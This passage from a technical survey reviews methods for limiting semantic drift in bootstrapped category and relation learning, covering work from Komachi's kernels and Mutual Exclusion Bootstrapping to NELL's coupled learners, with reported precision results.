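This divides the weight of each link by the square root of the product of the degrees at its two ends. In the example, Chicago has degree 2 and the others have degree 5, so the link between Chicago and Luxembourg falls from 1 to 0.32, and the link between France and Peru falls from 2 to 0.40. A generic pattern links everything it matches, which raises the degrees of all those items and so reduces the weight of the links between them.

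With Chicago as the seed, the two kernels give these scores:

| Kernel | $\alpha$ | Chicago | Luxembourg | France | Peru |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann | 0.1 | 1.27 | 1.47 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Von Neumann | 0.2 | 3.33 | 8.33 | 8.33 | 8.33 |
| Regularized Laplacian | 1 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Regularized Laplacian | 10 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Regularized Laplacian | 100 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

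The von Neumann kernel keeps the countries well below the cities when its parameter is 0.1, but at 0.2, just under the limit of 0.209, the countries reach the same level as Luxembourg. The regularized Laplacian keeps Chicago first over a much wider range of parameter values.

With a large enough $\alpha$, the well-connected instances overtake the seed under this kernel too, as the last row shows. As $\alpha$ grows, the scores from the normalized version above approach values proportional to the square root of each instance's degree. Komachi writes that the kernel tends to a uniform matrix, which would favour no instance over another, but that is true of the plain Laplacian, $D-A$, not the normalized one.

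Komachi also proves that, for $\alpha$ up to one half, the regularized Laplacian gives the same ranking as a procedure that runs in rounds:

$$F_{t+1}=-\alpha L F_t+(1-\alpha)F_0$$

$F_t$ holds the scores after round $t$, and $F_0$ marks the seeds. Simplified Espresso uses the seeds only at the start, whereas this procedure adds them back in every round. It is also practical for large collections, because a few rounds approximate the answer without inverting a huge matrix.

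### Results on the full benchmark

Komachi then compared the methods on more of the Senseval-3 words. The table gives the percentage of occurrences assigned the right sense:

| Method | Nouns | All words |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess the most frequent sense | 54.5 | 55.2 |
| Simplified Espresso | 44.1 | 42.8 |
| Espresso, run to convergence | 46.9 | 59.1 |
| Espresso, stopped at its best round | 66.5 | 63.6 |
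| Von Neumann kernel | 67.2 | 64.9 |
| Regularized Laplacian | 67.1 | 65.4 |

The kernels were more accurate than Espresso's best round by only less than two points. On "bank" alone they did slightly worse, identifying 65.1% and 62.8% of the less frequent senses, compared with Espresso's 67.4%. Their main benefit is that they don't require guessing when to stop. Each has one parameter, while Komachi counts more than eight in Espresso-style systems. The von Neumann kernel is still sensitive to its parameter, but the regularized Laplacian's accuracy was stable in tests with $\alpha$ from 0.001 to 1,000.

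At convergence, Espresso's filters added only three points for nouns but 16 for all words. Komachi says that without early stopping, Espresso performs more or less identically with or without the filters, which fits the result for nouns but not the one for all words.

Simplified Espresso also scored about ten points below the baseline of guessing the most frequent sense. If it had always drifted to that sense, as it did for "bank", it would have matched the baseline. Komachi explains this by noting that pointwise mutual information changes the weights in the matrix, so the principal eigenvector need not correspond to the most frequent sense. Frequency alone therefore does not reliably predict where a learner will drift.

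The program sometimes drifts from its seeds toward useful results. In a later experiment, Komachi used label propagation, which spreads labels through a graph, to collect travel-related queries from Japanese search logs, using the links people clicked as patterns. When $\alpha$ was 0.8, the five seeds ranked between 43rd and 1,362nd, so the program had moved away from them. Yet precision was higher with large values of $\alpha$ than with a very small one. Komachi's explanation is that the densely connected part of the click graph was itself about travel.

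### Choosing seeds and stop lists with HITS

If the final ranking doesn't depend on the seeds, a person can inspect it before bootstrapping starts. Kiso, Shimbo and colleagues (2011) built a procedure on this idea in *HITS-based Seed Selection and Stop List Construction for Bootstrapping*. They run Espresso without its cut-offs to get the HITS ranking of all instances, and a person checks the top of the list. If those instances belong to the target category, they become the seeds. If not, they go on a stop list of instances that Espresso may not extract, and the person chooses seeds in the usual way.

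The first option uses the influence of well-connected instances to the learner's advantage. Kiso and colleagues tested it on nine ambiguous nouns, treating the most frequent sense of each as the category to expand. They ran Espresso for five rounds with seven seeds, and compared seeds chosen by HITS with 1,000 random draws of correct seeds. Their main measure was mean average precision, which is higher when correct items rank earlier. It averaged 74.2% with HITS seeds and 68.4% with random ones.

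Most of that gain came from a few words. The score rose from 44.5% to 72.2% for "line", didn't change for "paper", and fell from 69.4% to 62.4% for "degree". To automate the test, the researchers skipped the inspection and assumed that the top-ranked occurrences had the most frequent sense. Given what Komachi found about pointwise mutual information, that assumption may have failed for "degree". If so, a person checking the list could have caught the problem.

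The stop-list experiments expanded each noun's second most frequent sense, using ten random seeds, ten blocked instances and 20 rounds. Mean average precision improved for all nine words, but the average rose only from 23.2% to 24.3%. Precision among the first ten results for "interest" rose more noticeably, from 69.6% to 81.0%. The average gain may have been so small because blocking ten instances leaves the rest of the dense region in place, along with the patterns that lead there.

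Phi, Santoso and colleagues later adapted HITS rankings to choose relation-extraction seeds from an existing resource, and reported better results than their baselines (*Ranking-Based Automatic Seed Selection and Noise Reduction for Weakly Supervised Relation Extraction*, 2018).

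## Competing categories, resampled seeds and drift detection

A stop list blocks unwanted words one at a time, but a learner gets far more counterexamples if it learns several categories at once and treats the members of each as non-members of the others. Thelen and Riloff's Basilisk did this with six categories, favouring words with strong evidence for one category and little for the rest. In 2007, Curran, Murphy and Scholz made the competition stricter in Mutual Exclusion Bootstrapping (MEB), which lets each word and each pattern belong to only one category.

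### Discarding what two categories claim

As Murphy and Curran describe the algorithm, MEB starts each round by counting how often every pattern occurs with the current members of each category. It permanently discards any pattern that occurs with members of two or more categories, and each category takes the highest-ranked patterns that remain. MEB then selects words in the same way, counting the patterns that extract them, but if patterns from two or more categories extract a word, MEB skips it only for that round.

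MEB therefore discards "live in X" once the pattern has occurred with both a known city and a known country. It also prevents the city learner in the matrix example from drifting to France and Peru. Suppose that learner also has a Country category, with France as its seed. MEB assigns "mayor of X" to City and "ambassador to X" to Country. Both patterns extract Luxembourg, so MEB adds it to neither list, and City never acquires the country patterns. The drawback is that Luxembourg is missing from both lists even though it is both a city and a country.

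Murphy and Curran call the assumption that every word has one sense "clearly false", and it fails badly for overlapping categories such as nationalities and languages. For these categories, MEB discards good patterns because the words they extract are ambiguous, even when each pattern picks out only one sense. MEB can also assign an ambiguous word to whichever category extracts it first. This is usually the category of the word's most common sense, which occurs in more patterns, but that isn't guaranteed.

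They tested MEB on Google's counts of short word sequences from about a trillion words of web text. The middle word of each five-word sequence was the candidate, and the two words on either side were the pattern. For names of people, places, organisations and similar things, 78% of the first 50 words per category were correct. Dropping the rightmost word reduced this to 74%, but dropping the leftmost word reduced it to 49%, presumably because English puts much of the evidence for a noun's category before the noun, as in "mayor of".

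MEB did worse on common nouns, averaging 44% on the first 50 words across 25 broad noun classes from the dictionary database WordNet, with five hand-picked seeds for each. Accuracy was 98% for locations and 92% for animals, but only 12% for cognition. Murphy and Curran attribute the gap partly to concrete categories having more coherent contexts. Concreteness can't explain the whole gap, since communication scored 94% and natural objects only 20%.

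### Weighted patterns and a pool that remembers

McIntosh and Curran, in *Weighted Mutual Exclusion Bootstrapping for Domain Independent Lexicon and Template Acquisition*, corrected two weaknesses of MEB in 2008. MEB ranks patterns by how many accepted words they match, and breaks ties in favour of the pattern that would bring in the most new candidates. That tie-break rewards generic patterns. Their program, WMEB, breaks ties by strength of association instead:

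$$\text{weight}(p)=\sum_{t}\chi^2(p,t)$$

The sum runs over the accepted words $t$ that pattern $p$ matches, and the $\chi^2$ statistic measures how far the co-occurrence of $t$ and $p$ departs from chance. WMEB ranks candidate words the same way, with words and patterns swapped.

The other weakness of MEB and Basilisk is that they reselect their working patterns every round. As the lists grow, general patterns match more accepted words and displace the precise early patterns. WMEB instead keeps every pattern it selects in a cumulative pool. This also makes the boundaries between categories stricter, because once two categories have competed for a word, they continue to compete for it.

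This table gives the precision of successive batches, averaged over the ten biomedical categories:

| Program | Words 1–100 | 101–200 | 201–300 | 301–400 | 401–500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMEB | 87.1% | 91.8% | 88.0% | 90.7% | 83.5% |
| Basilisk | 78.4% | 71.0% | 66.9% | 67.6% | 69.5% |
| MEB | 76.3% | 63.8% | 54.3% | 48.7% | 49.7% |

MEB is the strictest of the older programs but drifts fastest, so exclusion alone does not prevent drift. Over the first 500 words, MEB's precision rose from 58.6% to 77.8% with the weighting alone, to 76.4% with the pool alone, and to 88.2% with both.

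The advantage was much smaller on web text, where WMEB scored 74.2% over 200 words and MEB scored 73.2%. WMEB also did worse on full biomedical articles than on abstracts, with precision over the first 100 words falling from 87.1% to 67.8%. Precision for the antibody category fell from about 95% to 30%, because WMEB learned patterns from the methods sections and began extracting the names of companies that supply antibodies.

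When McIntosh and Curran raised the number of seeds from 5 to 100 per category, precision over the first 200 words fell for the programs that use strict exclusion, from 89.5% to 72.2% for WMEB and from 70.1% to 53.9% for MEB, while Basilisk's rose from 74.7% to 82.7%. With more seeds, many more patterns occur with two categories in the first rounds, and the strict programs discard them all. In the WordNet experiments, by contrast, MEB improved from 22% with five seeds to 59% with 100. Those seeds were the most frequent words in each class, and web usage distorts the frequencies ("thumbnail" ranked fifth among body parts), so any five of them were probably a poor sample.

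### Voting over fifty sets of seeds

Different seeds produce very different lists, so in 2009 McIntosh and Curran combined many lists using a method called bagging. They ran each program 50 times with different random seeds and ranked every word by the number of lists it appeared in, breaking ties by the earliest round in which any run had extracted it. An error that arises from only a few sets of seeds appears in few lists and therefore ranks low.

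With seeds drawn from about 2,100 terms that judges had already marked correct, Basilisk's precision over the first 1,000 words rose from 66.7% to 78.2%. WMEB's stayed at 78.6%. But anyone who has 2,100 checked terms hardly needs a bootstrapped learner, so McIntosh and Curran also drew seeds from the program's own output. They ran it once from the hand-picked seeds, then sampled from the first 500 words of the resulting list, giving the word at rank $r$ the probability

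$$P(r)=\frac{1}{500}\left(\frac1r+\frac1{r+1}+\cdots+\frac1{500}\right)$$

The top word has a 1.4% chance of being selected on each draw, the hundredth about 0.3%, and the last almost none. WMEB's precision rose to 81.0% overall, and from 62.0% to 72.1% for words 801 to 1,000. Basilisk's fell to 62.3%, probably because its first list contained too many errors to be a good source of seeds.

Surprisingly, WMEB did better with unchecked seeds than with checked ones. McIntosh and Curran credit the greater diversity of the sample. Another likely reason is that the checked terms included many that Basilisk had found, which were often rare words or misspellings and so made poor seeds.

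Voting can't remove errors that most sets of seeds produce. If a generic pattern leads nearly every run to the same dense group of wrong words, as in Komachi's analysis, voting will keep those words.

### Comparing new words with early and recent ones

In the same paper, McIntosh and Curran tried to detect drift while the program was running. If a list of female names is turning into a list of flowers, the next candidate should resemble the latest additions more than the first ones. They measured this with distributional similarity, which scores two words by how much the contexts they occur in overlap. For a candidate $t$ and a list of $N$ words,

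$$\text{drift}(t,n,m)=\frac{\text{sim}(L_{1\ldots n},t)}{\text{sim}(L_{(N-m)\ldots N},t)}$$

The numerator is the candidate's average similarity to the first $n$ words on the list, and the denominator is its average similarity to the last $m$. WMEB rejects the candidate if the ratio is below 0.2. McIntosh and Curran describe this as a 20% difference, but a ratio of 0.2 means the candidate is five times as similar to the recent words as to the early ones.

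Suppose the last five additions include Iris, Rose and Lily. If "tulip" has an average similarity of 0.01 to the first 100 names and 0.08 to the last five, its ratio is 0.125 and the program rejects it. If "Olivia" scores 0.12 and 0.06, its ratio is 2 and it passes.

The best setting compared the first 100 words with the last five. The filter's effect depended entirely on when it ran:

| WMEB | Words 1–200 | 401–600 | 801–1,000 | First 1,000 |
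|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 90.3% | 82.3% | 62.0% | 78.6% |
| Filter after the run | 90.2% | 82.3% | 62.1% | 78.6% |
| Filter in every round | 90.5% | 82.0% | 79.3% | 82.8% |

Filtering the finished list removed many wrong words, but others moved up to take their places because the program had already learned the patterns that produced them. This is good evidence of entrenchment. Rejecting a word during the run prevents it from supporting those patterns. In the last 200 words, precision rose from 41.5% to 87.5% for antibodies and from 33.0% to 92.0% for mutations.

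With ten random seed sets, precision for words 401 to 600 rose by an average of 6.3 points, from 66.8% to 73.1%. McIntosh and Curran chose the threshold by trial. A higher one made the lists much shorter, and a lower one had little effect.

The formula also fails in some cases. A word that resembles neither group, such as "ringtones" on a list of names, has a ratio near 1 and passes. A word like "Iris" also passes, because it is a name and resembles the early names. If the first 100 words are wrong, the detector will favor words that match the wrong meaning.

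### Stop categories and the work they hide

Nearly all the WMEB results above relied on stop categories, also called negative categories, which the program learns alongside the target categories and then discards. A learner of female names, for example, might use flowers and gemstones. For the biomedical experiments, McIntosh and Curran used amino acids, animals, body parts and organisms. These raised WMEB's precision over the first 400 words from 77.4% to 89.4%. The disease category had been drifting into body parts, and its precision over the first 100 words rose from 49% to 76%.

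Each stop category takes only five seeds, but someone has to know which categories to add. McIntosh (2010), in *Unsupervised discovery of negative categories in lexicon bootstrapping*, reports that a biomedical expert spent about 15 days on the task. The expert looked for drift in preliminary runs, added a stop category wherever the drift led, and adjusted its seeds by trial and error. The expert added organisms only after the earlier stop categories had caused the disease category to drift in a new direction. In effect, a person checked the program's output and fed corrections back as input, which is supervision even though nobody labelled a training set.

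Two further results support that reading. A second expert, working independently and with little knowledge of bootstrapping, produced seven stop categories that helped less than the first expert's four. For tumours they did harm, reducing precision from 39.5% to 16.3%. And the first expert's categories lost most of their benefit when McIntosh changed the seeds of the target categories, as the table shows. All its rows include the drift detector:

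| Stop categories | First 1,000 words | Words 801–1,000 | Words 801–1,000, random seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 62.1% | 58.5% |
| First expert's | 82.8% | 79.8% | 61.7% |
| Second expert's | 77.8% | 63.3% | not reported |
| Found during the run | 74.0% | 72.8% | 64.2% |
| Found earlier, used from the start | 81.4% | 72.7% | 70.8% |

In the last 200 words, the first expert's categories added nearly 18 points with the hand-picked seeds but only about three with random ones. The expert had probably fitted them to the drift that the hand-picked seeds produced. In the first column, removing the stop categories lowers the score by 14 points, whereas adding the drift detector had raised it by only four.

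The last two rows come from NEG-FINDER, McIntosh's program for finding stop categories automatically. It saves words that the drift detector rejects and that occur at least 50 times. Once it has 20, it clusters them by distributional similarity until one cluster has at least five words, and those words become the seeds of a new stop category in the next round. The best version kept one store of rejected words for each target category and another for all of them together. Its categories included body parts ("eyes", "legs", "retinas"), people ("men", "parents", "relatives"), nationalities, and a mixture of units and other fragments ("days", "Hz", "Torr").

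NEG-FINDER can respond only after drift occurs. One version created its five categories in rounds 83, 85, 126, 130 and 150 of 200. McIntosh therefore also restarted the learner with the discovered categories in place from the first round, which brought precision within 1.4 points of that achieved with the better expert's categories. With random seeds, the discovered categories did better than that expert's.

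### Using relations to hold categories in place

In *Relation Guided Bootstrapping of Semantic Lexicons*, McIntosh, Yencken and colleagues (2011) looked for constraints in the relations between categories. Their method runs WMEB for 20 rounds, which gives each category about 100 words, then checks every pair of categories for words that often occur near each other. If it finds at least ten such pairs of words, and enough patterns that link them, it starts to bootstrap a relation without anyone supplying a name or seeds. One relation it found links proteins to the cells that express them.

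From then on, the method learns pairs as well as single words. One half of a new pair must already be on its category's list. If the other half is new, it must match at least one of its own category's patterns and none of the patterns of any competing category. With this type checking, a doubtful candidate for the cell category needs support from a known protein as well as from the cell patterns.

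Without stop categories, relations between different categories raised precision over the first 1,000 words from 66.3% to 75.1%, close to the 77.8% that WMEB reached with the expert's stop categories. Combining these relations with the stop categories gave 82.0%. Relations within a single category, such as pairs of diseases, helped much less (69.2%), probably because both halves of a pair can drift together.

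The experiments from 2008 to 2011 share the same ten categories and hand-picked seeds, which makes them easy to compare but means they are not independent tests. They also all come from one small group of researchers. The weak results on web text suggest that the size of these gains depends heavily on the text collection.

### Neural networks and language models

Nagesh and Surdeanu (2018), in *Keep Your Bearings*, classified names with a ladder network, a neural network that trains on labelled and unlabelled data together. It learns both to classify the few labelled examples and to reconstruct clean versions of deliberately corrupted inputs. This removes the need to promote labels in rounds. They reported improvements of 62% to 200% over the best earlier baseline on two datasets and described the method as robust to drift.

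Other researchers kept the rounds but changed what carries over between them. *SetExpan* (2019) describes a program that empties its pool of patterns at the start of every round so that bad patterns can't persist. WMEB does the opposite, keeping a cumulative pool so that good early patterns aren't displaced. *Empower Entity Set Expansion via Language Model Probing* (2020) goes further than *SetExpan*. Its program uses a language model to propose a name for the category, such as "country", and rescores every word in each round, including those it has already accepted, so an early mistake can drop off the list.

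*Guiding Corpus-based Set Expansion by Auxiliary Sets Generation and Co-Expansion* (2020) brought back stop categories but generated them automatically. In one example, the program started with Australia, France and Germany. When it expanded this set alone, it added Brussels and Paris. When it also generated and expanded rival sets of regions and cities, it added Italy, Canada and Norway instead. Adding about five words per round worked best. With fewer, a single wrong word had too much influence on the next round, and with many more, the program updated its patterns too rarely to benefit from working in rounds.

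Yan, Han and Sun (2021), in *Progressive Adversarial Learning for Bootstrapping*, trained a separate neural classifier in each round to set the category boundary. A generator network proposes new members. The classifier learns to be confident about the seeds and previously accepted words but uncertain about the new proposals, while the generator learns to propose words that the classifier confidently assigns to the right category. Each classifier starts as a copy of the previous round's, stays fixed once trained, and continues to score the choices made in its own round. This discourages the generator from making its early choices worse as it learns later ones.

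They started with ten seeds per category and measured precision at three points in the run, on one dataset with four categories (CoNLL) and one with eleven (OntoNotes):

| Method | CoNLL, step 5 | Step 10 | Step 20 | OntoNotes, step 5 | Step 10 | Step 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTB, using distance from the seeds | 78.5% | 71.0% | 62.2% | 42.2% | 36.6% | 32.3% |
| BootstrapNet, the generator without classifiers | 92.0% | 88.3% | 80.8% | 60.2% | 52.1% | 43.1% |
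| BootstrapGAN, with classifiers | 98.7% | 94.8% | 86.4% | 63.0% | 57.1% | 48.9% |
| BootstrapGAN, pre-trained on outside data | 98.0% | 96.4% | 91.8% | 68.5% | 60.3% | 50.7% |

Precision was higher with the classifiers than without them at every step, but it still fell by 12 points on CoNLL and 14 on OntoNotes between steps 5 and 20. This may be partly because each new classifier treats previously accepted words as correct examples, so an early error still becomes training data. Outside data halved the decline on CoNLL but not on OntoNotes.

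These appear to be the most recent round-by-round measurements for this task. Newer systems often have no comparable rounds. *Exploring the Implicit Semantic Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes one that restricts a language model's output to a fixed list of candidates, then ranks the candidates by repeated sampling. *Navigating Taxonomic Expansions of Entity Sets Driven by Knowledge Bases* (Amendola, Cofone and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single growing list with a graph of increasingly broad categories, each defined by a logical formula. A user of such a graph could see a move from "city" to "place" and decline it.

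The closest recent analogue of the earlier bootstrapping loop extracts facts already stored in a language model. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024) describes prompting GPT-4o-mini for facts about the engineer Vannevar Bush, then about the things named in the answers, and so on to a depth of ten. This produced 101 million facts about 2.9 million entities. The model's weights stay fixed, so a false answer can lead to further questions but can't retrain the model. The paper estimates that 31% of the facts are true and another 61% plausible, but these figures cover the whole collection and don't show whether answers get worse with depth.

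Such a run can still drift off topic. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) prompts the model to return nothing if an item lies outside a chosen topic, such as ancient Babylon. *LLMpedia* (2026) describes a similar check on each new item before the program queries the model about it. For runs without a topic, *LLMpedia* cites work by Giordano and Razniewski in which changing the starting item altered the results about as much as repeating the same run. Basilisk was far more sensitive to its seeds, but it had to stay within one category, whereas these runs are meant to cover as much as they can.

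## The constraints that tie NELL's learners together

NELL combines competing categories, type checking, and comparisons between programs that use different kinds of evidence. Carlson calls this approach coupled learning. The program learns many categories and relations at once, people specify how these fit together, and what one learner accepts limits what the others may accept. Carlson compared coupled and uncoupled versions of the same programs, which shows both the benefits and the drawbacks of the constraints.

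### Three kinds of constraint

A learned category works as a function $f$ that takes a noun phrase and returns true or false. A learned relation does the same with a pair of phrases.

An output constraint links two functions that take the same input. In NELL it is usually mutual exclusion:

$$f_{\text{city}}(x)\rightarrow\neg f_{\text{scientist}}(x)$$

If the city learner accepts Boston and the pattern "mayor of X", both become counterexamples for the scientist learner. An output constraint can also make one category a subset of another, so that every athlete is a person.

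A compositional constraint links a relation to the categories of its arguments, which is type checking:

$$f_{\text{in sector}}(x_1,x_2)\rightarrow f_{\text{company}}(x_1)\wedge f_{\text{sector}}(x_2)$$

The learner can accept that Unocal is in the oil sector only if Unocal counts as a company and oil counts as an economic sector.

A multi-view constraint applies when the evidence about a phrase divides into two parts, or views, either of which should be enough to classify it:

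$$x=\langle x_1,x_2\rangle,\qquad f_1(x_1)=f_2(x_2)$$

"Pittsburgh" follows "mayor of" in sentences and appears in lists of cities on web pages. A program that reads only the sentences and one that reads only the lists should agree on whether Pittsburgh is a city.

Mutual Exclusion Bootstrapping treats all categories as mutually exclusive. In coupled learning, people list the exclusive pairs, so they can leave out pairs of categories that share names. For example, they can leave out city and sports team because "Pittsburgh" can mean either.

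### How the Coupled Pattern Learner works

Carlson's Coupled Pattern Learner (CPL) runs the bootstrapping loop of patterns and instances for every predicate (category or relation) at the same time. Each round has four steps.

First, CPL applies the patterns it promoted in the previous round. For each predicate, it keeps the 1,000 new candidate instances that occur with the largest number of those patterns. It collects candidate patterns from recently promoted instances in the same way. For a relation, the pattern is the text between the two phrases, up to five words.

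The second step enforces mutual exclusion. CPL keeps a candidate instance $i$ only if

$$n_{\text{own}}(i)\ \ge\ 3\,n_{\text{rival}}(i)$$

Here $n_{\text{own}}$ counts how often the candidate instance occurs with the predicate's own promoted patterns, and $n_{\text{rival}}$ counts how often it occurs with the patterns of exclusive predicates. The same test applies to candidate patterns, except that it counts occurrences with instances instead of patterns.

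Suppose "live in X" occurs 2,000 times with known cities and 1,500 times with known countries. CPL rejects it because it would need 4,500 occurrences with cities, three times its count with countries. If "mayor of X" occurs 300 times with known cities and 10 times with the known country Luxembourg, it passes easily. Mutual Exclusion Bootstrapping would discard both patterns. The ratio makes CPL more tolerant of ambiguous words and of the mistakes in any large collection of web text. However, Carlson chose the value 3 without testing others, and later raised it to 10 for the NELL prototype, again without a formal comparison.

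In the third step, CPL ranks the remaining candidates with the same scores as in the four-city example. These scores ignore rivals, so CPL relies on the filter to remove patterns such as "war with X" first.

The pattern score, which is the share of a pattern's occurrences that involve accepted instances, also gives a perfect 1.0 to a pattern that occurs only twice, both times with a seed. An earlier version of the program penalised such rare patterns by putting a floor under the denominator:

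$$\text{Precision}(p)=\frac{\sum_{i\in I}\text{count}(i,p)}{\max\bigl(\text{count}(p),\,c_{25}\bigr)}$$

where $c_{25}$ is the 25th percentile of the candidate patterns' counts.

Finally, CPL promotes the best candidates, up to 100 instances and five patterns per predicate. It also type-checks relations at this point. Each argument must occur with at least one promoted pattern for its category and must not already belong to a mutually exclusive category. This test is fairly weak, because an argument needs only one pattern to pass, while a phrase needs two to join the category.

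### The same learner without its constraints

As a control, Carlson removed the filter and the type checks to make the Uncoupled Pattern Learner (UPL). He ran both programs for ten rounds on his 514 million sentences, with 44 categories and 27 relations, mostly about companies and sports. Every predicate had 15 seeds. Each category also had five seed patterns based on Hearst's, and each relation had five false pairs as counterexamples. Another five relations produced nothing in any of his tests.

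He sampled 30 instances per predicate and had each one judged by majority vote of three workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. He checked 100 of these verdicts himself and found that 96 were right. Three of the four mistakes were correct facts that the workers had rejected, so the precision figures may be slightly low.

| | CPL | UPL, cut to the same number | UPL, everything |
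|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, categories | 78% | 62% | 41% |
| Precision, relations | 89% | 79% | 69% |
| Average instances per category | 360 | | 960 |
| Average instances per relation | 95 | | 463 |

The middle column counts only UPL's earliest promotions for each predicate, up to the number CPL made. In this comparison, CPL's lead for categories shrinks from 37 points to 16, so more than half of its advantage came from promoting fewer instances and the rest from promoting better ones. When all promotions are counted, CPL had the higher precision on 55 predicates and UPL on 12. With equal numbers of promotions, the thesis reports 46 to 10 in a table but 37 to 8 in the text. Either result would be very unlikely by chance.

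The constraints cause the learner to miss many correct facts. Multiplying the totals by precision, weighted by the size of each list, gives about 12,500 correct and 3,300 wrong category instances for CPL, compared with 17,700 correct and 24,500 wrong for UPL. UPL also found about 7,600 correct relation instances, more than three times CPL's 2,300, but made about 4,900 errors instead of 230. Someone who planned to check every fact by hand might prefer UPL's output, but the extra errors do much more harm to a program that trains on its own output.

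The averages also don't show that some categories hardly needed constraints. UPL promoted 1,000 cities, the maximum possible in ten rounds, and all 30 in the sample were correct. The city learner is the usual illustration of drift, but it did not measurably drift here. UPL did worst on small categories. It promoted more than 900 instances each for furniture, rooms, reptiles and sports leagues, and at most 7% of them were correct. CPL promoted between 11 and 55 for each of these, with precision between 64% and 100%. UPL kept promoting instances after the real members ran out, whereas CPL's filter left it with few candidates to promote.

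CPL kept promoting countries for too long. It promoted 1,000 names as countries with an estimated precision of 57%, which would mean about 570 were correct. Far fewer countries exist, so either the list contained many variant and historical names or the workers were too lenient in judging them.

### Removing one constraint at a time

CPL and UPL differ in both exclusion and type checking, so comparing them can't show which one causes the difference in their results. Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues separated the two in an earlier experiment, reported in *Coupling Semi-Supervised Learning of Categories and Relations* (2009). They ran three versions of a similar program for 15 rounds on the same text, with 16 categories and 14 relations. The program ranked instances with a simple probabilistic classifier, and whenever it promoted a relation instance, it also added the two arguments to their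 categories. A judge assessed 30 instances per predicate without knowing which version had produced them.

In one version, predicates did not share newly promoted items, so the only counterexamples for each predicate were the other predicates' seeds, a small, fixed set. Another version kept mutual exclusion but dropped type checking.

| Version | Categories, round 5 | Round 10 | Round 15 | Relations, round 5 | Round 10 | Round 15 |
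|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All constraints | 92% | 82% | 83% | 92% | 84% | 84% |
| No sharing of promoted items | 84% | 70% | 63% | 88% | 84% | 66% |
| No type checking | 89% | 84% | 79% | 57% | 48% | 42% |

Dropping type checking reduced the precision of relations within five rounds but made no significant difference to categories. For "athlete plays for team", precision after 15 rounds was 100% with all constraints and 0% without type checks. The version without type checks promoted 458 instances per relation instead of 191, but nearly all the additional ones were wrong.

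Sharing mattered more as the run went on. Without it, categories got steadily worse, while relations held up until round 10 and then lost 18 points. This is probably because type checks depend on the category lists, so relations deteriorate once those lists have filled with errors.

Three categories did badly even with every constraint in place. Country finished at 40%, with entries such as "Bayfield Peninsula". Hobby fell to 20% after the program learned the pattern "the types of X", which extracts almost any plural noun. Economic sector fell to 50% as it filled with academic fields such as "Behavioral Science". Carlson and colleagues expected that adding more categories would help by supplying more counterexamples.

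The ontology for the CPL experiment included academic fields and several other categories added partly as counterexamples, such as actor, politician and scientist for athlete and coach. After ten rounds, CPL's precision for hobbies was 77%, compared with 40% at the same point in 2009. Precision for economic sectors barely changed, rising from 57% to 60%. The programs and judges also differed, so the new categories may not explain the improvement. These categories serve the same purpose as the stop categories in the biomedical experiments, and they also require human effort that is easy to overlook.

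### Lists and tables

Web pages also present facts in lists and tables, and SEAL, the Set Expander for Any Language, extracts them by finding the template around known examples. Carlson illustrates this with six US states. A search for all six names finds a page that lists members of the House of Representatives by state. In the page's code, the same characters surround each of the six names. SEAL uses those characters as a template, or wrapper, and extracts whatever else appears inside it. This wrapper extracts all 50 states, but also the territories of Guam, Puerto Rico, American Samoa and the Virgin Islands.

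His version, Coupled SEAL (CSEAL), discards any page whose wrapper extracts a known member of a rival category. If the ontology had a territory category that already contained Guam, CSEAL would discard this page, along with the correct states on it. This filter is much stricter than CPL's, which allows up to a quarter of the counted occurrences to involve rivals.

CSEAL also type-checks relations. It promotes an instance only if at least two wrappers extract it, and it counts only one page per web domain, so an error repeated across thousands of pages built from one site's template counts only once. Carlson tested CSEAL with the same predicates, number of rounds and judging method as before, but searched the live web instead of his collection of sentences. He used SEAL as the uncoupled control.

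| Program | Precision, categories | Instances per category | Precision, relations | Instances per relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL | 59% | 976 | 91% | 149 |
| CSEAL | 78% | 271 | 91% | 23 |

For categories, CSEAL's advantage came almost entirely from promoting fewer instances. When both programs' lists were cut to the same length, CSEAL averaged 78% and SEAL 76%. CSEAL did better on 22 predicates and worse on 18, a difference that could easily be chance.

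The constraints removed about 85% of the relation instances without raising precision. According to Carlson, precision did not rise because SEAL was already strict about relations. It searches for pages that contain both members of known pairs, and its wrappers must match the text between the two names as well as the text around them. A page that meets these conditions is usually a table of the relation's instances.

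The strict filter also left some categories empty. SEAL found about 1,000 products with 77% precision and 1,000 professions with 57%, while CSEAL found none of either. One wrong entry in a rival category makes the filter reject every page that contains the same phrase, so errors in other categories may have blocked good lists.

### Requiring sentences and lists to agree

CPL and CSEAL tend to make different mistakes. CPL sometimes cuts phrases short, for instance extracting "Journal" from "publications such as the Journal of Artificial Intelligence". CSEAL rarely does that, because its wrappers mark where each entry begins and ends. But it may treat ordinary list formatting as a meaningful template and extract every list item on a page, including those in the navigation menu.

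The Meta-Bootstrap Learner (MBL) uses this difference. It runs both programs and promotes only instances that both have proposed and that satisfy exclusion and type checking, up to 100 per predicate in each round. Both programs then continue from the shared list.

After ten rounds, MBL had 90% precision for categories and 95% for relations, the highest of the five programs. Its list of countries had 207 entries and 93% precision, whereas CPL's had reached its limit of 1,000. MBL also found 127 products and 171 professions, while CSEAL on its own had found none. MBL's lists were cleaner, so this result fits the idea that errors in rival categories had blocked CSEAL.

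With the number of category instances held equal, MBL averaged 91% precision against CPL's 85%, and 92% against CSEAL's 82%, so its shorter lists don't fully explain its better precision. Carlson did not test a version that required agreement but dropped exclusion and type checking, so his results don't show how much agreement would achieve without them.

The loss was again greatest for relations. MBL averaged 26 instances per relation and found none for 13 of the 27. CPL alone had found 583 companies' economic sectors with 93% precision, and 238 pairs of opposing teams with 100%. CSEAL found no instances of either relation, so MBL had no support for CPL's instances and promoted none. NELL's designers therefore relaxed the rule so that one program could promote a fact without support if it assigned the fact high enough confidence.

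### From 71 predicates to a million constraints

By 2018, according to Mitchell and colleagues, NELL was learning more than 4,100 functions tied together by over a million constraints. Each category had at least five classifiers, which used different evidence: the spelling of a phrase, the text around it in stored pages, text found by live web searches, the structure of lists, and word embeddings. Some categories had a sixth classifier that used images. Each relation had four classifiers. The multi-view constraint required all the classifiers for the same category or relation to agree.

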